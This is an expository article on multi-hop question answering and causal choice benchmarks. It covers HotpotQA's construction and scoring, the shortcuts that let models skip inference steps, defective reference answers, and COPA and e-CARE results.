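# Multi-hop and causal reasoning benchmarks as tests of whether language models chain inferences

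## What chaining inferences means and how a benchmark can test it

Multi-hop question answering requires a system to combine two or more facts to answer a question. Causal reasoning tasks require similar inferences about events, such as choosing which of two candidates is the more likely effect of a given cause. Researchers use both to test whether a language model (a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word) can chain inferences, meaning that it uses the result of one step to take the next. The scores can be hard to interpret because a model can often reach the right answer without chaining inferences.

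Take the question "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HOTPOTQA*, used it to explain how they collected HotpotQA, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles. The question does not name the person it asks about, so the intended solution has two steps:

1. Find the singer and songwriter of Radiohead: Thom Yorke.
2. Find Thom Yorke's date of birth: 7 October 1968.

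Until the first step has produced a name, the second has nothing to look up.

Suppose a model is asked when the singer of Radiohead was born and is given ten paragraphs, only one of which contains a date of birth. The model can match "when" and "born" to that date and answer correctly without working out who the singer is. It would give the same answer if the question named a different band. The model might also answer correctly without using the paragraphs. If enough of its training text mentions Radiohead near Thom Yorke's birth date, it may have learned to link the band directly to the date, without first identifying Yorke as the singer.

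### The vocabulary

A hop is one inference step, usually finding a fact that the next step needs. A multi-hop question is one that people should be able to answer only by combining two or more facts. A bridge entity is a person, place or thing, not named in the question, that links the first fact to the second. The context is the text that comes with the question. Its supporting facts are the sentences or paragraphs that the intended chain uses, and its distractors are the paragraphs that the chain doesn't use. A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer while skipping at least one intended step.

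The number of hops in a question depends on how the facts are divided among passages. A biography of Yorke will usually give his date of birth and his role in Radiohead in the same sentence. The question has one hop if the context includes that sentence, but two if the facts are in separate articles. *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) calls the notion of a hop ambiguous. Its example is a question about who was US president when the Second World War began, which needs two passages unless a single passage states both facts. The survey's formal definition requires a set of more than one passage that together entail the answer. Read literally, this is too weak, because a passage that entails the answer by itself still does so when a second is added. The definition should also require that no single passage entails the answer.

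Some multi-hop questions have no bridge entity. "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" takes two independent lookups and then a comparison of their results. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) handles such differences by drawing each question as a graph, with a node for each step and an arrow wherever one step uses the output of another. The Radiohead question becomes two nodes joined by an arrow, and the basketball question becomes two nodes that each have an arrow to a third.

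Two scores are standard for answers in free text. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for word overlap. In *SQuAD* (2016), the paper behind an earlier and mostly single-hop reading dataset, both measures ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and F1 ignores word order as well. Suppose the reference is "7 October 1968" and the model answers "October 1968". Both of the model's words are in the reference, so precision is 2/2. They cover two of the reference's three words, so recall is 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

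F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.667 / 1.667 = 0.8

The exact-match score for the same answer is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and the dataset's score is the average over its questions. On multi-hop questions, a model can get partial credit even when it fails the first hop. If it identifies the wrong musician, but that musician was also born in 1968, it gets one word in three right and scores 0.33.

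### Three abilities under one name

People use "multi-hop reasoning" for at least three abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

One kind of chaining is joining facts found in a supplied text. HotpotQA and the later datasets MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA test this. The text contains everything the model needs, and the model has to pick out the right facts and connect them. The test is imperfect because a model that already knows Yorke's birthday can ignore the text.

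Another way to chain inferences is to join facts remembered from training, without consulting a text or writing down the intermediate result. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, call this latent multi-hop reasoning. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intermediate result, or bridge, is 1984, and the answer is the United States. A model could also reach this answer by two shortcuts. It may have seen the actress's name near "United States" many times in training, or it may have learned that "the country of" often precedes "United States". Their dataset, SOCRATES, aims to exclude questions that can be answered by either shortcut.

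The remaining ability is writing the steps out, which researchers call chain of thought. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) illustrates how this differs from answering directly, using a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". A model can write that the performer is John Lennon, whose spouse is Yoko Ono, or it can reply "Yoko Ono" at once. After writing "John Lennon", the model reads the name back as input and only has to answer a one-hop question. A model that replies at once has to produce the bridge and use it inside the network. One benchmark for written reasoning is *GRACE* (2026), which takes questions from MuSiQue, 2WikiMultihopQA and two sets of exam-style logic problems, and prompts models to reason step by step with citations to the supplied documents.

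Where the facts come from and whether the model writes down the intermediate answer are separate choices. Small changes to a prompt can change what a question tests. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) considers a prompt about the mother of the singer of "Superstition". If the prompt first identifies the singer as Stevie Wonder, the model has only one fact left to recall. If it first names his mother, the model can copy the answer.

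| Ability | Source of the facts | Multi-hop tests | Causal tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joining supplied facts | The context | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue | Judging whether a given causal chain holds |
| Latent multi-hop reasoning | Training | SOCRATES | Choosing a cause or effect, with an immediate answer |
| Chain of thought | Either | GRACE, or any dataset above with a step-by-step prompt | The same tasks with written reasons |

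### The causal counterpart

A causal chain links events rather than facts about people and places. If A causes B and B causes C, then A may lead to C, and B corresponds to the bridge entity. Causal choice tasks such as e-CARE give the model one event, the premise, and two candidate causes or effects, the hypotheses. The event in between is usually unstated, so the model has to supply it from memory. *ReCo* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with the premise "playing basketball" and the candidate effects "gets a technical foul" and "gets a red card". A solver could reason that a game can produce a dispute and that a dispute on a basketball court can end in a technical foul. It could also pick "technical foul" because that phrase and "basketball" tend to appear in the same texts. Both routes lead to the correct choice, and random guessing is right half the time.

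In the Radiohead case, the conclusion is certain: if Yorke is the singer and Yorke was born on 7 October 1968, then the singer was born on that date. A causal chain supports only "A may lead to C", because both links can be true without A leading to C. Xiong and colleagues concentrate on two ways this happens. In a threshold effect, A produces too little of B for B to bring about C: swimming in the sea makes people swallow some salt water, and swallowing salt water causes dehydration, but a swimmer swallows tens of millilitres and dehydration takes hundreds. In scene drift, the two links belong to different situations: basketball leads to disputes and disputes lead to red cards, but the red cards belong to football. In their task, a model must judge whether a causal chain still holds after one more link is added. *Com²* (2025), a later causal benchmark, uses the same two defects. It prompts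 a language model to write three five-event chains from one starting event: a sound one, one with scene drift and one with a threshold effect.

Philosophers disagree about whether causation is transitive. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) cites David Lewis as saying it is and Christopher Hitchcock as saying it isn't, but notes that even those who deny it accept transitivity in simple chains where the last event would not have happened without the first. In *Causal networks or causal islands?*, Johnson and Ahn (2015) found that people readily agree that exercising leads to drinking water by making someone thirsty, but resist saying that sex leads to nausea by way of pregnancy, although each link in that chain is strong. The answer key for a causal benchmark therefore depends more on human judgment than the answer key for questions about birth dates. A model that mechanically joins every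 pair of links will also get some items wrong, so a good causal test has to include chains where the first event doesn't count as a cause of the last.

### Three standards for genuine multi-step inference

Researchers have not agreed on one definition of genuine multi-step inference. Three candidate standards, called here "dependence", "mediation" and "transfer", cover most of what they test for.

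Dependence means that the answer relies on every fact the chain needs. If a tester deletes the sentence that identifies Yorke as Radiohead's singer, a model that relies on the context should no longer have grounds for answering. If the tester changes the birth date in the text, the answer should change too. The model that picked the only date in the context fails, because its answer stays the same when the sentence about the band is deleted. Similarly, in the causal version, a model told that the swimmer swallowed no water should no longer infer dehydration from swimming.

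Mediation means that the answer depends on those facts through the intermediate result. An answer can depend on both facts without mediation. For example, a model might check whether the context identifies Radiohead's singer and contains a birth date, decline to answer if either is missing, and otherwise return the only date it can see. Removing either fact changes its output, but it never uses Yorke's name to choose the date. A benchmark can detect this by adding a second musician with a different birthday and rewriting the text so that this musician sings in Radiohead. A model that chains will then give the second musician's birthday.

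*Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes connected reasoning, in which a model uses the result of one step to select or interpret the next fact, from disconnected reasoning, in which it combines outputs from separate parts of the context without any step informing another. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing written reasoning directly by altering a step that should matter and checking whether the final answer changes. If it doesn't, the written reasoning is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

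Transfer means that the ability to chain inferences carries over to new combinations of facts. A model might chain correctly from bands to singers to birthdays because it has practised that pattern thousands of times, yet fail on every other pattern. Balesni and colleagues built a test around invented people so that a model could not already know the answers. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The model learns these two facts separately, then has to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse. No training text connects Russ to Showing, so the model cannot have memorised the pair. A model can know both facts and still fail, as the title of *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) indicates.

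Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning more strictly, as a search in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on the results of earlier steps. A dataset in which every question takes exactly two hops of a familiar pattern cannot test this, because a network could in principle run a fixed routine of two lookups. Passing the three standards on such questions would show that a model can chain inferences, but not whether it can work out how long the chain needs to be.

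### Why accuracy alone meets none of them

An accuracy score counts right answers to unaltered questions. It cannot establish dependence, because no fact has been removed, or mediation, because it covers only the final answer. Testing for transfer requires knowing what was in the model's training data, which outsiders do not know for most large models. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two ways that training data can spoil a test. If the data included the test questions, the model may only be reproducing them. If it included many similar questions, the model may be completing a familiar pattern instead of working the problem out.

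A calculation by Trivedi and colleagues in *MuSiQue* shows that the score can mislead, because a model that skips steps can outscore one that takes them all. Let p be the probability that a model performs any one step correctly, and assume that the steps are independent. A model that takes all k steps then succeeds with probability at most p^k. Let r be the probability of getting the last step right without the results of the earlier ones, for example because the question asks for a currency and the context mentions only one. With p = 0.9, a model that takes every step scores at most 0.81 on two-hop questions and about 0.66 on four-hop questions. A model that takes only the last step, with r = 0.7, scores 0.7 on both, so it does better on the four-hop questions despite skipping three steps.

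A low score can also be misleading. A model that combines facts perfectly but knows each one with probability 0.7 will answer only 49% of two-hop questions correctly, because it is missing some of the facts. The SOCRATES evaluation therefore counts only questions whose separate facts the model already gets right. This filter does not remove shortcuts, which dataset builders have to prevent when they write the questions. In terms of the calculation, they need r to be smaller than p^k, so that a model scores best by taking every step.

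## HotpotQA: how it was built and what its score measures

HotpotQA contains 112,779 questions about Wikipedia articles, each with an answer and a list of supporting facts. Some earlier multi-hop datasets took their questions from databases of facts, which limited the questions to relations recorded in the database. Yang and colleagues wanted more varied questions, so they paid online workers to write them from text. The workers were largely responsible for making sure that each question needed two paragraphs.

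### How workers wrote the questions

In pilot studies, workers who received arbitrary sets of paragraphs could rarely think of a meaningful multi-hop question. The researchers therefore looked for paragraphs that were already connected:

1. They took a copy of English Wikipedia from October 2017 and extracted every hyperlink in the first paragraph of each article. This gave them a graph with an arrow from article A to article B wherever A's first paragraph links to B. B can then usually serve as the bridge entity, as Thom Yorke does for Radiohead.
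2. They restricted B to a hand-picked set of pages. Countries make poor bridges because the articles that link to them have little in common, and workers struggled with technical subjects such as the IPv4 internet protocol. The team drew up 591 categories of popular pages, tried out sample pairs from each, and kept the categories that tended to allow multi-hop questions.
3. A program picked one of these pages at random, picked an article that links to it, and showed both first paragraphs to a worker.
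4. The worker wrote a question that needed both paragraphs, answered it, and marked the sentences that determined the answer. These are the supporting facts.

The program followed this procedure about three quarters of the time. Otherwise it drew two articles from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as the world's highest mountains, and the worker wrote a question comparing them. Some of these had to be yes/no questions, so that one article would not be enough to answer them. For example, "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" can be answered from the Iron Maiden article alone, but asking whether the two bands come from the same country requires both articles.

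Workers earned bonuses for writing the most questions and for writing them quickly. That may be one reason some of them wrote mostly single-hop questions, which the team then filtered out.

### How the team chose the test questions

The team read between three and ten questions from each of the most prolific workers, who together had written more than 70% of the data. If nearly all of a worker's sampled questions needed only one paragraph to answer, the team put all of that worker's questions into a training set called "train-easy", which has 18,089 questions. This separates out the questions of careless workers but misses the occasional single-hop question from a careful one.

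The researchers then trained their own model on part of the remaining data and tested it on the rest, rotating the parts until it had attempted every question. It answered 60% correctly and with high confidence, and these 56,814 questions became the "train-medium" set. The researchers classed the other 37,876 as hard and split them at random into another training set of 15,661, a development set of 7,405 and two test sets of 7,405 each.

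Every development and test question is therefore one that a 2018 model failed or was unsure about. The team counted 92.0% of the development questions as multi-hop, compared with 93.3% of the medium questions, so "hard" here doesn't mean more hops. The clearest difference was in questions that ask for something matching two descriptions, which made up 32% of the medium set and 15% of the development set. The filter probably also tended to put questions with wrong reference answers in the development and test sets, because a model can't confidently match a wrong answer.

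### Ten paragraphs or all of Wikipedia

In the distractor setting, the model receives the two paragraphs the worker saw and eight others from Wikipedia, all in random order. A search selects the eight by ranking paragraphs on the words and word pairs they share with the question, giving rare ones more weight. The model therefore also has to pick out the useful sentences from others on similar subjects. However, the search doesn't guarantee that the added paragraphs contain a competing answer. For the Radiohead question, it could return eight paragraphs about rock music that include no birth dates.

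Removing the distractor paragraphs improved the 2018 baseline only modestly. Its answer F1 on the development set rose from 58.28 with all ten paragraphs to 63.58 with only the two needed ones. Even when given only the supporting facts, the baseline reached just 66.98.

In the full-wiki setting, the system has to find the paragraphs itself among the first paragraphs of more than five million articles, so a low score partly reflects the search engine. The first hop also matters more, because the system may need its result to find the second article. A search for the words of the Radiohead question will probably find the band's article, but the question doesn't contain Yorke's name, so his article is harder to find until the system has worked out who he is. Comparison questions usually name both of their subjects. The baseline searched only once per question and kept the top ten paragraphs.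 Its F1 on questions written from a bridge pair fell from 59.09 in the distractor setting to 30.42 in the full-wiki setting, while its F1 on comparison questions fell only from 55.05 to 50.70.

### About half of the questions are chains

Yang and colleagues sorted 100 questions from the development and test sets by the reasoning they need:

| Type | Share | Example | Is it a chain? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
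| Find a bridge entity, then a fact about it | 42% | The team of the player who was MVP of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic | Yes |
| Compare two entities | 27% | Whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members | No |
| Find what matches several properties | 15% | The former Pittsburgh Pirate nicknamed "The Cobra" | No |
| Infer a property through a bridge entity | 6% | The city of a Marine unit, by way of the air station where it is based | Yes |
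| Other, with more than two supporting facts | 2% | The other towns in the ward that gave a Japanese shop chain its name | Yes, in this example |
| Single-hop | 6% | | No |
| Unanswerable | 2% | | No |

Comparison questions require several facts but not a chain of inferences. For example, to check whether the bands LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members, a model can count either band's members first. A model can also get about half of the yes/no comparison questions right by guessing.

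Questions whose answer must match several properties are an even weaker test. A solver asked which former Pirate was called "The Cobra" can answer from Dave Parker's own paragraph, which gives his nickname and describes him as a former Major League player. Unless another Cobra appears in the context, the solver doesn't need to list the former Pirates and the people called "The Cobra" and look for the overlap. The paragraph about the Pirates only confirms the answer.

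About 50 of the 100 sampled questions are chains in which one result leads to the next fact. With a sample this small, the true share could be ten percentage points higher or lower. A model that handled lookups and comparisons perfectly but could not chain inferences could still get a respectable score.

### Scoring the supporting facts

HotpotQA uses exact match and F1 for answers. It also asks systems to list the supporting facts, and scores the list by comparing it with the worker's. A joint score combines the two by multiplying their precisions and their recalls for each question:

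joint precision = answer precision × supporting-fact precision

joint recall = answer recall × supporting-fact recall

joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

One question in the dataset asks for the earlier band of a Mother Love Bone musician who died shortly before the group's album "Apple" came out. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the crowd worker marked five supporting sentences. Suppose a model answers "the band Malfunkshun" and lists four sentences, three of which are among the five. Scoring ignores "the", so one of the two remaining words is right, which gives an answer precision of 0.5 and an answer recall of 1. For the sentences, precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/5. Joint precision is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and joint recall is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, which gives a joint F1 of 0.46. Scored separately, the answer and the sentence list would each have an F1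 of 0.67. A model's joint F1 on the dataset is its average over all questions.

The 2018 baseline was the kind of reading network that led on SQuAD at the time. On the distractor test set, its F1 was 58.99 for answers, 66.62 for supporting facts and 41.37 jointly. On the full-wiki test set, the corresponding scores were 34.40, 40.69 and 17.85.

To estimate human performance, the researchers had at least three more workers answer each of 1,000 questions, then scored the original worker against whichever new response matched best. The original workers' F1 was 91.40 for answers and 82.55 for answers and supporting sentences combined. Models are tested slightly differently, because the dataset stores only one reference answer for each question. Workers disagreed about which sentences supported the answer. Their joint exact match was only 52.30, meaning that in nearly half of the cases the answer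 or the sentence list differed from the best-matching response.

A high supporting-fact score shows that a system can pick out the relevant sentences, but it is weak evidence of chaining because the answer doesn't have to depend on those sentences. In the baseline, one component chose the answer and another classified each sentence. They shared their lower layers, but the answer component didn't have to use the chosen sentences. A model could pick the only birth date in the context, then list the sentence containing it along with any sentence that mentions Radiohead's singer. It would get full marks for both the answer and the supporting facts without using Yorke's name to find the date. The list is also unordered, so it can't show which fact led to which. A low score doesn't rule out chaining either, because people often chose different sentences.

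### Recent scores on the original answers

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested 36 models on the distractor setting. They used 1,000 questions from the development set, excluding yes/no questions, and scored answers by exact match. When asked to reason step by step, 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters had a median score of 58.0%. Six other models, most of them larger, scored between 55% and 64%. Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model from Alibaba, scored 66.0% with its built-in reasoning mode off, but it was tested on only 100 of the questions, so the margin of error is about nine points either way.

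The 2018 baseline had an exact match of 45.46% on the test set, about 20 points below the model's 66% eight years later. The scores are only loosely comparable, since the baseline was trained on HotpotQA and its test included yes/no questions. Even so, 66% is surprisingly low for a model that scored 98.9% on competition mathematics in the same study.

Written reasoning hardly helped on HotpotQA. Ariel and colleagues also forced immediate answers by starting the reply for the model and cutting it off after 64 tokens (word pieces). With step-by-step reasoning, the median small model scored 0.7 points higher than with immediate answers on HotpotQA, and 59 points higher on grade-school mathematics. The models may join the facts without writing anything down, or most of the questions may not require chained inferences. Many of the remaining wrong answers may also have causes other than faulty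 reasoning, in which case more reasoning can't fix them.

Some answers were clearly marked wrong because of their format. When asked for just the answer, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scored 18.8% if only answers inside the requested box counted, and 61.3% if unboxed answers counted too. The figures in the paragraphs above exclude most of these errors, but they still depend on matching the reference answer word for word.

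### Wrong and ambiguous reference answers

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked HotpotQA's reference answers while building "platinum benchmarks", their name for cleaned samples of older datasets on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave 250 HotpotQA questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 66 badly written questions, most of them so open-ended that nobody could list all the valid answers, and corrected wrong reference answers for another six. In total, at least 72 of the 250 questions (29%) were defective. The true number may be higher because the method misses a bad question if every model gives the reference answer.

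They also added valid alternatives to the answer key. One question asks which Mexican and American actress has Ethel Houbiers as her French voice, and the only reference answer is "Salma Hayek Pinault". The answer "Salma Hayek" gets an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 0.8.

With the cleaned questions and longer lists of accepted answers, most of the errors disappeared. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, made no errors on the remaining 184 questions. Mistral Small made ten, and none of the other 24 models and settings tested made more than four. Vendrow and colleagues attribute 91% of the models' errors on the original sample to the benchmark. That figure excludes cases like Salma Hayek, because they had a language model accept equivalent answers before counting.

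Both studies tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model. It scored 62.4% by exact match in the 2026 study but made only one error on the 184 cleaned questions. Bad questions can explain only part of this gap. If the model had failed all 66 removed questions, it would still have answered 183 of 250 correctly, or 73%. Most of the remaining difference is probably due to exact match rejecting valid wordings, although the samples and prompts also differed. The low 2026 scores are therefore poor evidence that models fail at multi-hop questions. The near-perfect scores on the cleaned questions don't show that models chain inferences either, because cleaning the answer key doesn't remove shortcuts.

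The cleaning may also slightly inflate the models' scores. A question was considered for removal only if some model had got it wrong, so bad questions that every model answered "correctly" stayed in.

### What the errors do near the ceiling

When the best F1 was 59, a few bad reference answers made little difference to the ranking of models. They matter much more once models answer nearly all of the sound questions correctly. Let d be the share of defective questions, s the share of sound questions that a model gets right, and m the share of defective questions on which it happens to give the reference answer. Its score is then

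score = (1 − d) × s + d × m

If d = 0.288, as in the audit, a model A that gets every sound question right and matches the reference on half of the defective ones scores 0.712 + 0.144 = 85.6%. A model B that gets 97% of the sound questions right but matches the reference on 65% of the defective ones scores 0.691 + 0.187 = 87.8%, so it ranks higher although it reasons less well. Model B could have got its extra matches by training on HotpotQA and learning how its workers tended to phrase answers, or by having seen the questions before.

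Small improvements near the ceiling are therefore hard to interpret, because a two-point gain might come from better reasoning or from a closer fit to the dataset's mistakes.

### How researchers use HotpotQA now

Many recent papers have replaced exact match with more lenient scoring. *Agents-K1* (2026), on organising knowledge for AI agents, checks whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the response and separately uses GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the response is correct. The containment check would accept "Salma Hayek Pinault" inside a full sentence but still reject "Salma Hayek". It would also pass a response to a comparison question that named both candidates without choosing one. *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (2026) grades responses with GPT-5-mini, using a prompt from an earlier study that found 98% agreement between human and model judgments.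 A model judge can accept other wordings, but it still relies on the original reference answers, so errors in those answers still affect the score.

Reported scores for systems that search for their own evidence are now much higher than the exact-match results. *WFM* (2026) describes a system that searches a graph of wiki pages and searches again if the first results are insufficient. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 89.6% in "Open" mode, where the model can fill gaps in the retrieved text from memory, and 84.3% in "Reject" mode, which is stricter about evidence. Memory therefore seems to account for about five points of the score. Repeated search suits bridge questions because the system can use a name from the first page to look for the next, but the final accuracy doesn't show whether it did so on a particular question.

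Other researchers use only a small part of the dataset. In *KGCaRe*, Verma, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) evaluate a retrieval system on 500 development questions. At a score of 60%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about four points either way, which is too wide to rank systems with similar scores reliably. hakari-bench's *NanoMTEB-v2 / hotpot_qa* drops the answers and uses 200 questions as search queries over 10,000 documents, with 400 correct query–document matches in total, so it measures only document retrieval.

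New uses have also turned up defects in the original files. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a mixed-language version, includes all but 230 of the 23,066 questions in the hard training set and the development set. Fifty of those gaps trace back to HotpotQA records with a blank sentence or a supporting-fact label that points to a nonexistent sentence. Only two of the 50 are in the development set, so these defects hardly affect scores.

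*When History Lies* (2026) uses all 7,405 development questions to measure how much irrelevant text lowers a small model's F1. The model answers each question twice, once with all ten paragraphs and once with only those that contain supporting facts. Both versions require the same chain of inferences, so the difference in F1 can't show whether the model followed that chain in either one.

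## COPA, e-CARE and ExCAR: what the causal tasks ask

Unlike HotpotQA, which supplies the facts that a model has to join, the best-known causal choice tasks supply only a question, so the model has to recall whatever links the cause to the effect. Each question also covers just one cause and one effect, which makes it harder to tell whether a model that answers correctly has chained any inferences.

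*e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset of 21,324 causal questions. ExCAR, despite its similar name, is a method for answering such questions, which the same five researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology described in *ExCAR* (2021). They tested it on COPA, an older English dataset, and on C-COPA, a Chinese dataset of 3,258 questions that they built themselves.

### A premise and two candidates

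COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) has 1,000 questions, half for development and half for testing. One gives the premise that a man broke his toe and asks whether the cause was that he got a hole in his sock or that he dropped a hammer on his foot. In *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, Gordon describes the task as selecting the alternative that "more plausibly" has a causal relation with the premise, so the wrong alternative doesn't have to be impossible. Another question asks what happened as a result of someone knocking on a neighbour's door. The neighbour could have left the house, but is more likely to have invited the person in.

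C-COPA uses the same format, with events from Chinese news reports. e-CARE does too, but adds an explanation to each question:

- Premise: Tom heats a copper block over a fire while holding it in his bare hand.
- Question: what is the effect?
- Hypothesis 1: His fingers feel burnt immediately. (correct)
- Hypothesis 2: The block does not change.
- Explanation: Copper is a good thermal conductor.

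A solver could reason step by step that the fire heats the block, the copper carries the heat to Tom's hand, and the heat burns his fingers. A model could also choose the first hypothesis because texts about fire often mention burns. Unlike a HotpotQA question, this one has no passage stating the intermediate steps, so a tester can't delete a step and see whether the answer changes. Similarly, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the premises in COPA and e-CARE are part of the question and give no background for answering it.

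Dalal, Arcan and Buitelaar (2023) argue in *CALM-Bench* that choosing the more likely cause or effect requires causal knowledge but could be just information retrieval, without causal reasoning. They also cite psychological research in which people inferred the missing step between two related events they read about. For example, a reader told that Anna put butter in a hot pan and that the butter melted will infer that the heat melted it. A language model might make the same inference, but it doesn't need to if it has seen many texts about melting butter.

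### How workers wrote the e-CARE questions

Du and colleagues started from the explanations and had workers write questions to fit them:

1. They took general statements from GenericsKB, a collection of claims such as "Trees remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere". They kept the 1% with the highest quality scores, then dropped long or complex statements, statements about named things, and statements that only classify, such as that a monkey is a mammal. This left 19,746.
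2. They gave each statement to between one and three workers, who wrote a cause and an effect that the statement would explain. Workers could skip a statement if nothing came to mind.
3. A program picked either the cause or the effect at random to serve as the premise. The worker then wrote a wrong alternative to the other event, as close as possible to the right one but not just its negation.
4. A filtering program replaced wrong alternatives that were too easy to spot.

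The same statement can support very different questions. The one about copper also explains why designers would put copper tubes into a computer that disperses heat badly. A model that knew the general rule could answer both questions, but having learned only to associate fire with burns wouldn't help it answer the one about the computer. Standard accuracy is scored on each question separately, so it doesn't show whether a model answers such pairs consistently.

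Step 4 is a form of adversarial filtering, which uses a model to find and remove easy items. People who write wrong answers tend to leave accidental clues in them, such as a characteristic tone or word choice. In each of 25 rounds, the program trained the language model RoBERTa on part of the dataset and applied it to the rest. For each question, it drew 20 wrong hypotheses from other questions and could swap in the one that RoBERTa was least able to distinguish from the right answer. The filter seems to have removed most of the clues, since models given the two hypotheses without the premise scored only 54% to 56%.

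The filter also made the dataset unusually hard for RoBERTa, much as HotpotQA's test set consists of questions that a particular 2018 model failed. RoBERTa scored 70.73% on the finished e-CARE, behind the similar model BERT at 75.38%. *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports the reverse order on COPA, which had no such filter, with RoBERTa at 80.5% and BERT at 75.4%. The e-CARE ranking therefore probably reflects the filter more than any difference in how well the two models reason.

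Du and colleagues contradict themselves about which model did best. In their text they name ALBERT, another relative of BERT, with 73.86%, but in their table BERT scores highest, with 75.38%, and ALBERT scores 74.60%.

### Scores of later models

BERT and its relatives needed training on thousands of e-CARE questions to reach these scores. Of the five later models in this table, all but Llama 2 7B do better without any:

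| Model | COPA | e-CARE | Tested by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, trained on each task | 75.4% | 75.4% | Gao and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 68.4% | Chi and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.7% | 77.8% | Chi and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.8% | 81.4% | Chi and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 98.1% | 84.5% | Gao and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.1% | 86.1% | Chi and colleagues |
| People | | 92.0% | Du and colleagues |

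The newest of these models are from early 2024, so current models have probably closed more of the gap on e-CARE. COPA had almost no gap left, and Dalal and colleagues already considered it solved in 2023.

Models could score above the human figure, which comes from only 200 questions. The people who answered them could also choose "none of the above", an option that the models did not have. Some of the remaining errors may reflect missing knowledge. One e-CARE item requires knowing what lysozyme does to bacteria, and a model that lacks this fact could get it wrong however well it reasons.

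As on HotpotQA, writing out the reasoning made little difference on e-CARE. When Chi and colleagues asked their four models to think step by step, scores changed by −1.2 to +1.3 points.

The two-choice format may also overstate how well models reason about causes. Gao and colleagues split each question into two yes/no questions, one per candidate, asking whether the candidate and the premise are causally related. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 68.2% on COPA and from 84.5% to 71.2% on e-CARE. Answering "yes" every time would score 50%. GPT-4 accepted 97.9% of COPA's correct pairs but also 61.5% of the incorrect ones. The original question only required it to pick the candidate more obviously related to the premise.

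The drop on COPA is partly due to the new test, because a less plausible effect can still be an effect. That explanation is weaker for e-CARE, because its workers were told not to write wrong alternatives that could also be true causes or effects. GPT-4 still accepted 42.5% of e-CARE's wrong alternatives.

### Does training on one causal task help with another?

If models learned to reason causally from e-CARE, the skill should carry over to other causal tasks. Du and colleagues trained BERT on e-CARE and then on COPA, and its COPA score rose from 70.4% to 75.4%. In a similar experiment, Dalal and colleagues measured a rise of 13 points from 64%, and concluded that causal knowledge and reasoning transfer between tasks.

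But their other results suggest that almost any practice at choosing between plausible events helps a model on COPA, probably because COPA has so few training questions. Training BERT first on a task about the most likely explanation for two observations raised its COPA score by almost as much, 11 points. None of the five other tasks they tried improved BERT's score on e-CARE, and training on COPA first lowered it by four points. e-CARE has nearly 15,000 training questions, so other tasks have less to add.

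### Explanations and the CEQ score

e-CARE also has a second task, in which the model receives a cause and its correct effect and has to write a sentence explaining the connection. Three workers judged each explanation in a sample. They accepted 89.5% of the human explanations but only 20.0% of those by GPT-2, a 2019 model that Du and colleagues had trained for the task. GPT-4 did far better without such training: in the 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, 85% of its explanations were valid.

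Scoring explanations automatically is harder. On BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference text, GPT-2 scored 32.0 and GPT-4 only 6.5, although people ranked GPT-4's explanations higher. GPT-4's explanations were longer and worded differently from the reference text, which lowers BLEU scores.

Du and colleagues proposed a different measure, the Causal Explanation Quality (CEQ) score, which doesn't use a reference text. It estimates how much more strongly the cause and effect seem to be connected once the explanation is added to one of them. With C for the cause, E for the effect, X for the explanation and cs for causal strength:

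CEQ = cs(C, E | X) − cs(C, E)

cs(C, E | X) = the larger of cs(C + X, E) and cs(C, E + X)

The plus sign means putting two texts together. To get the strength between two texts, the measure adds up the strengths between each word of the first and each word of the second, then divides by the total number of words. The strength between two words v and w depends on how often they occur in a large body of text:

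cs(v, w) = count(v, w) / (count(v) × count(w)^0.66)

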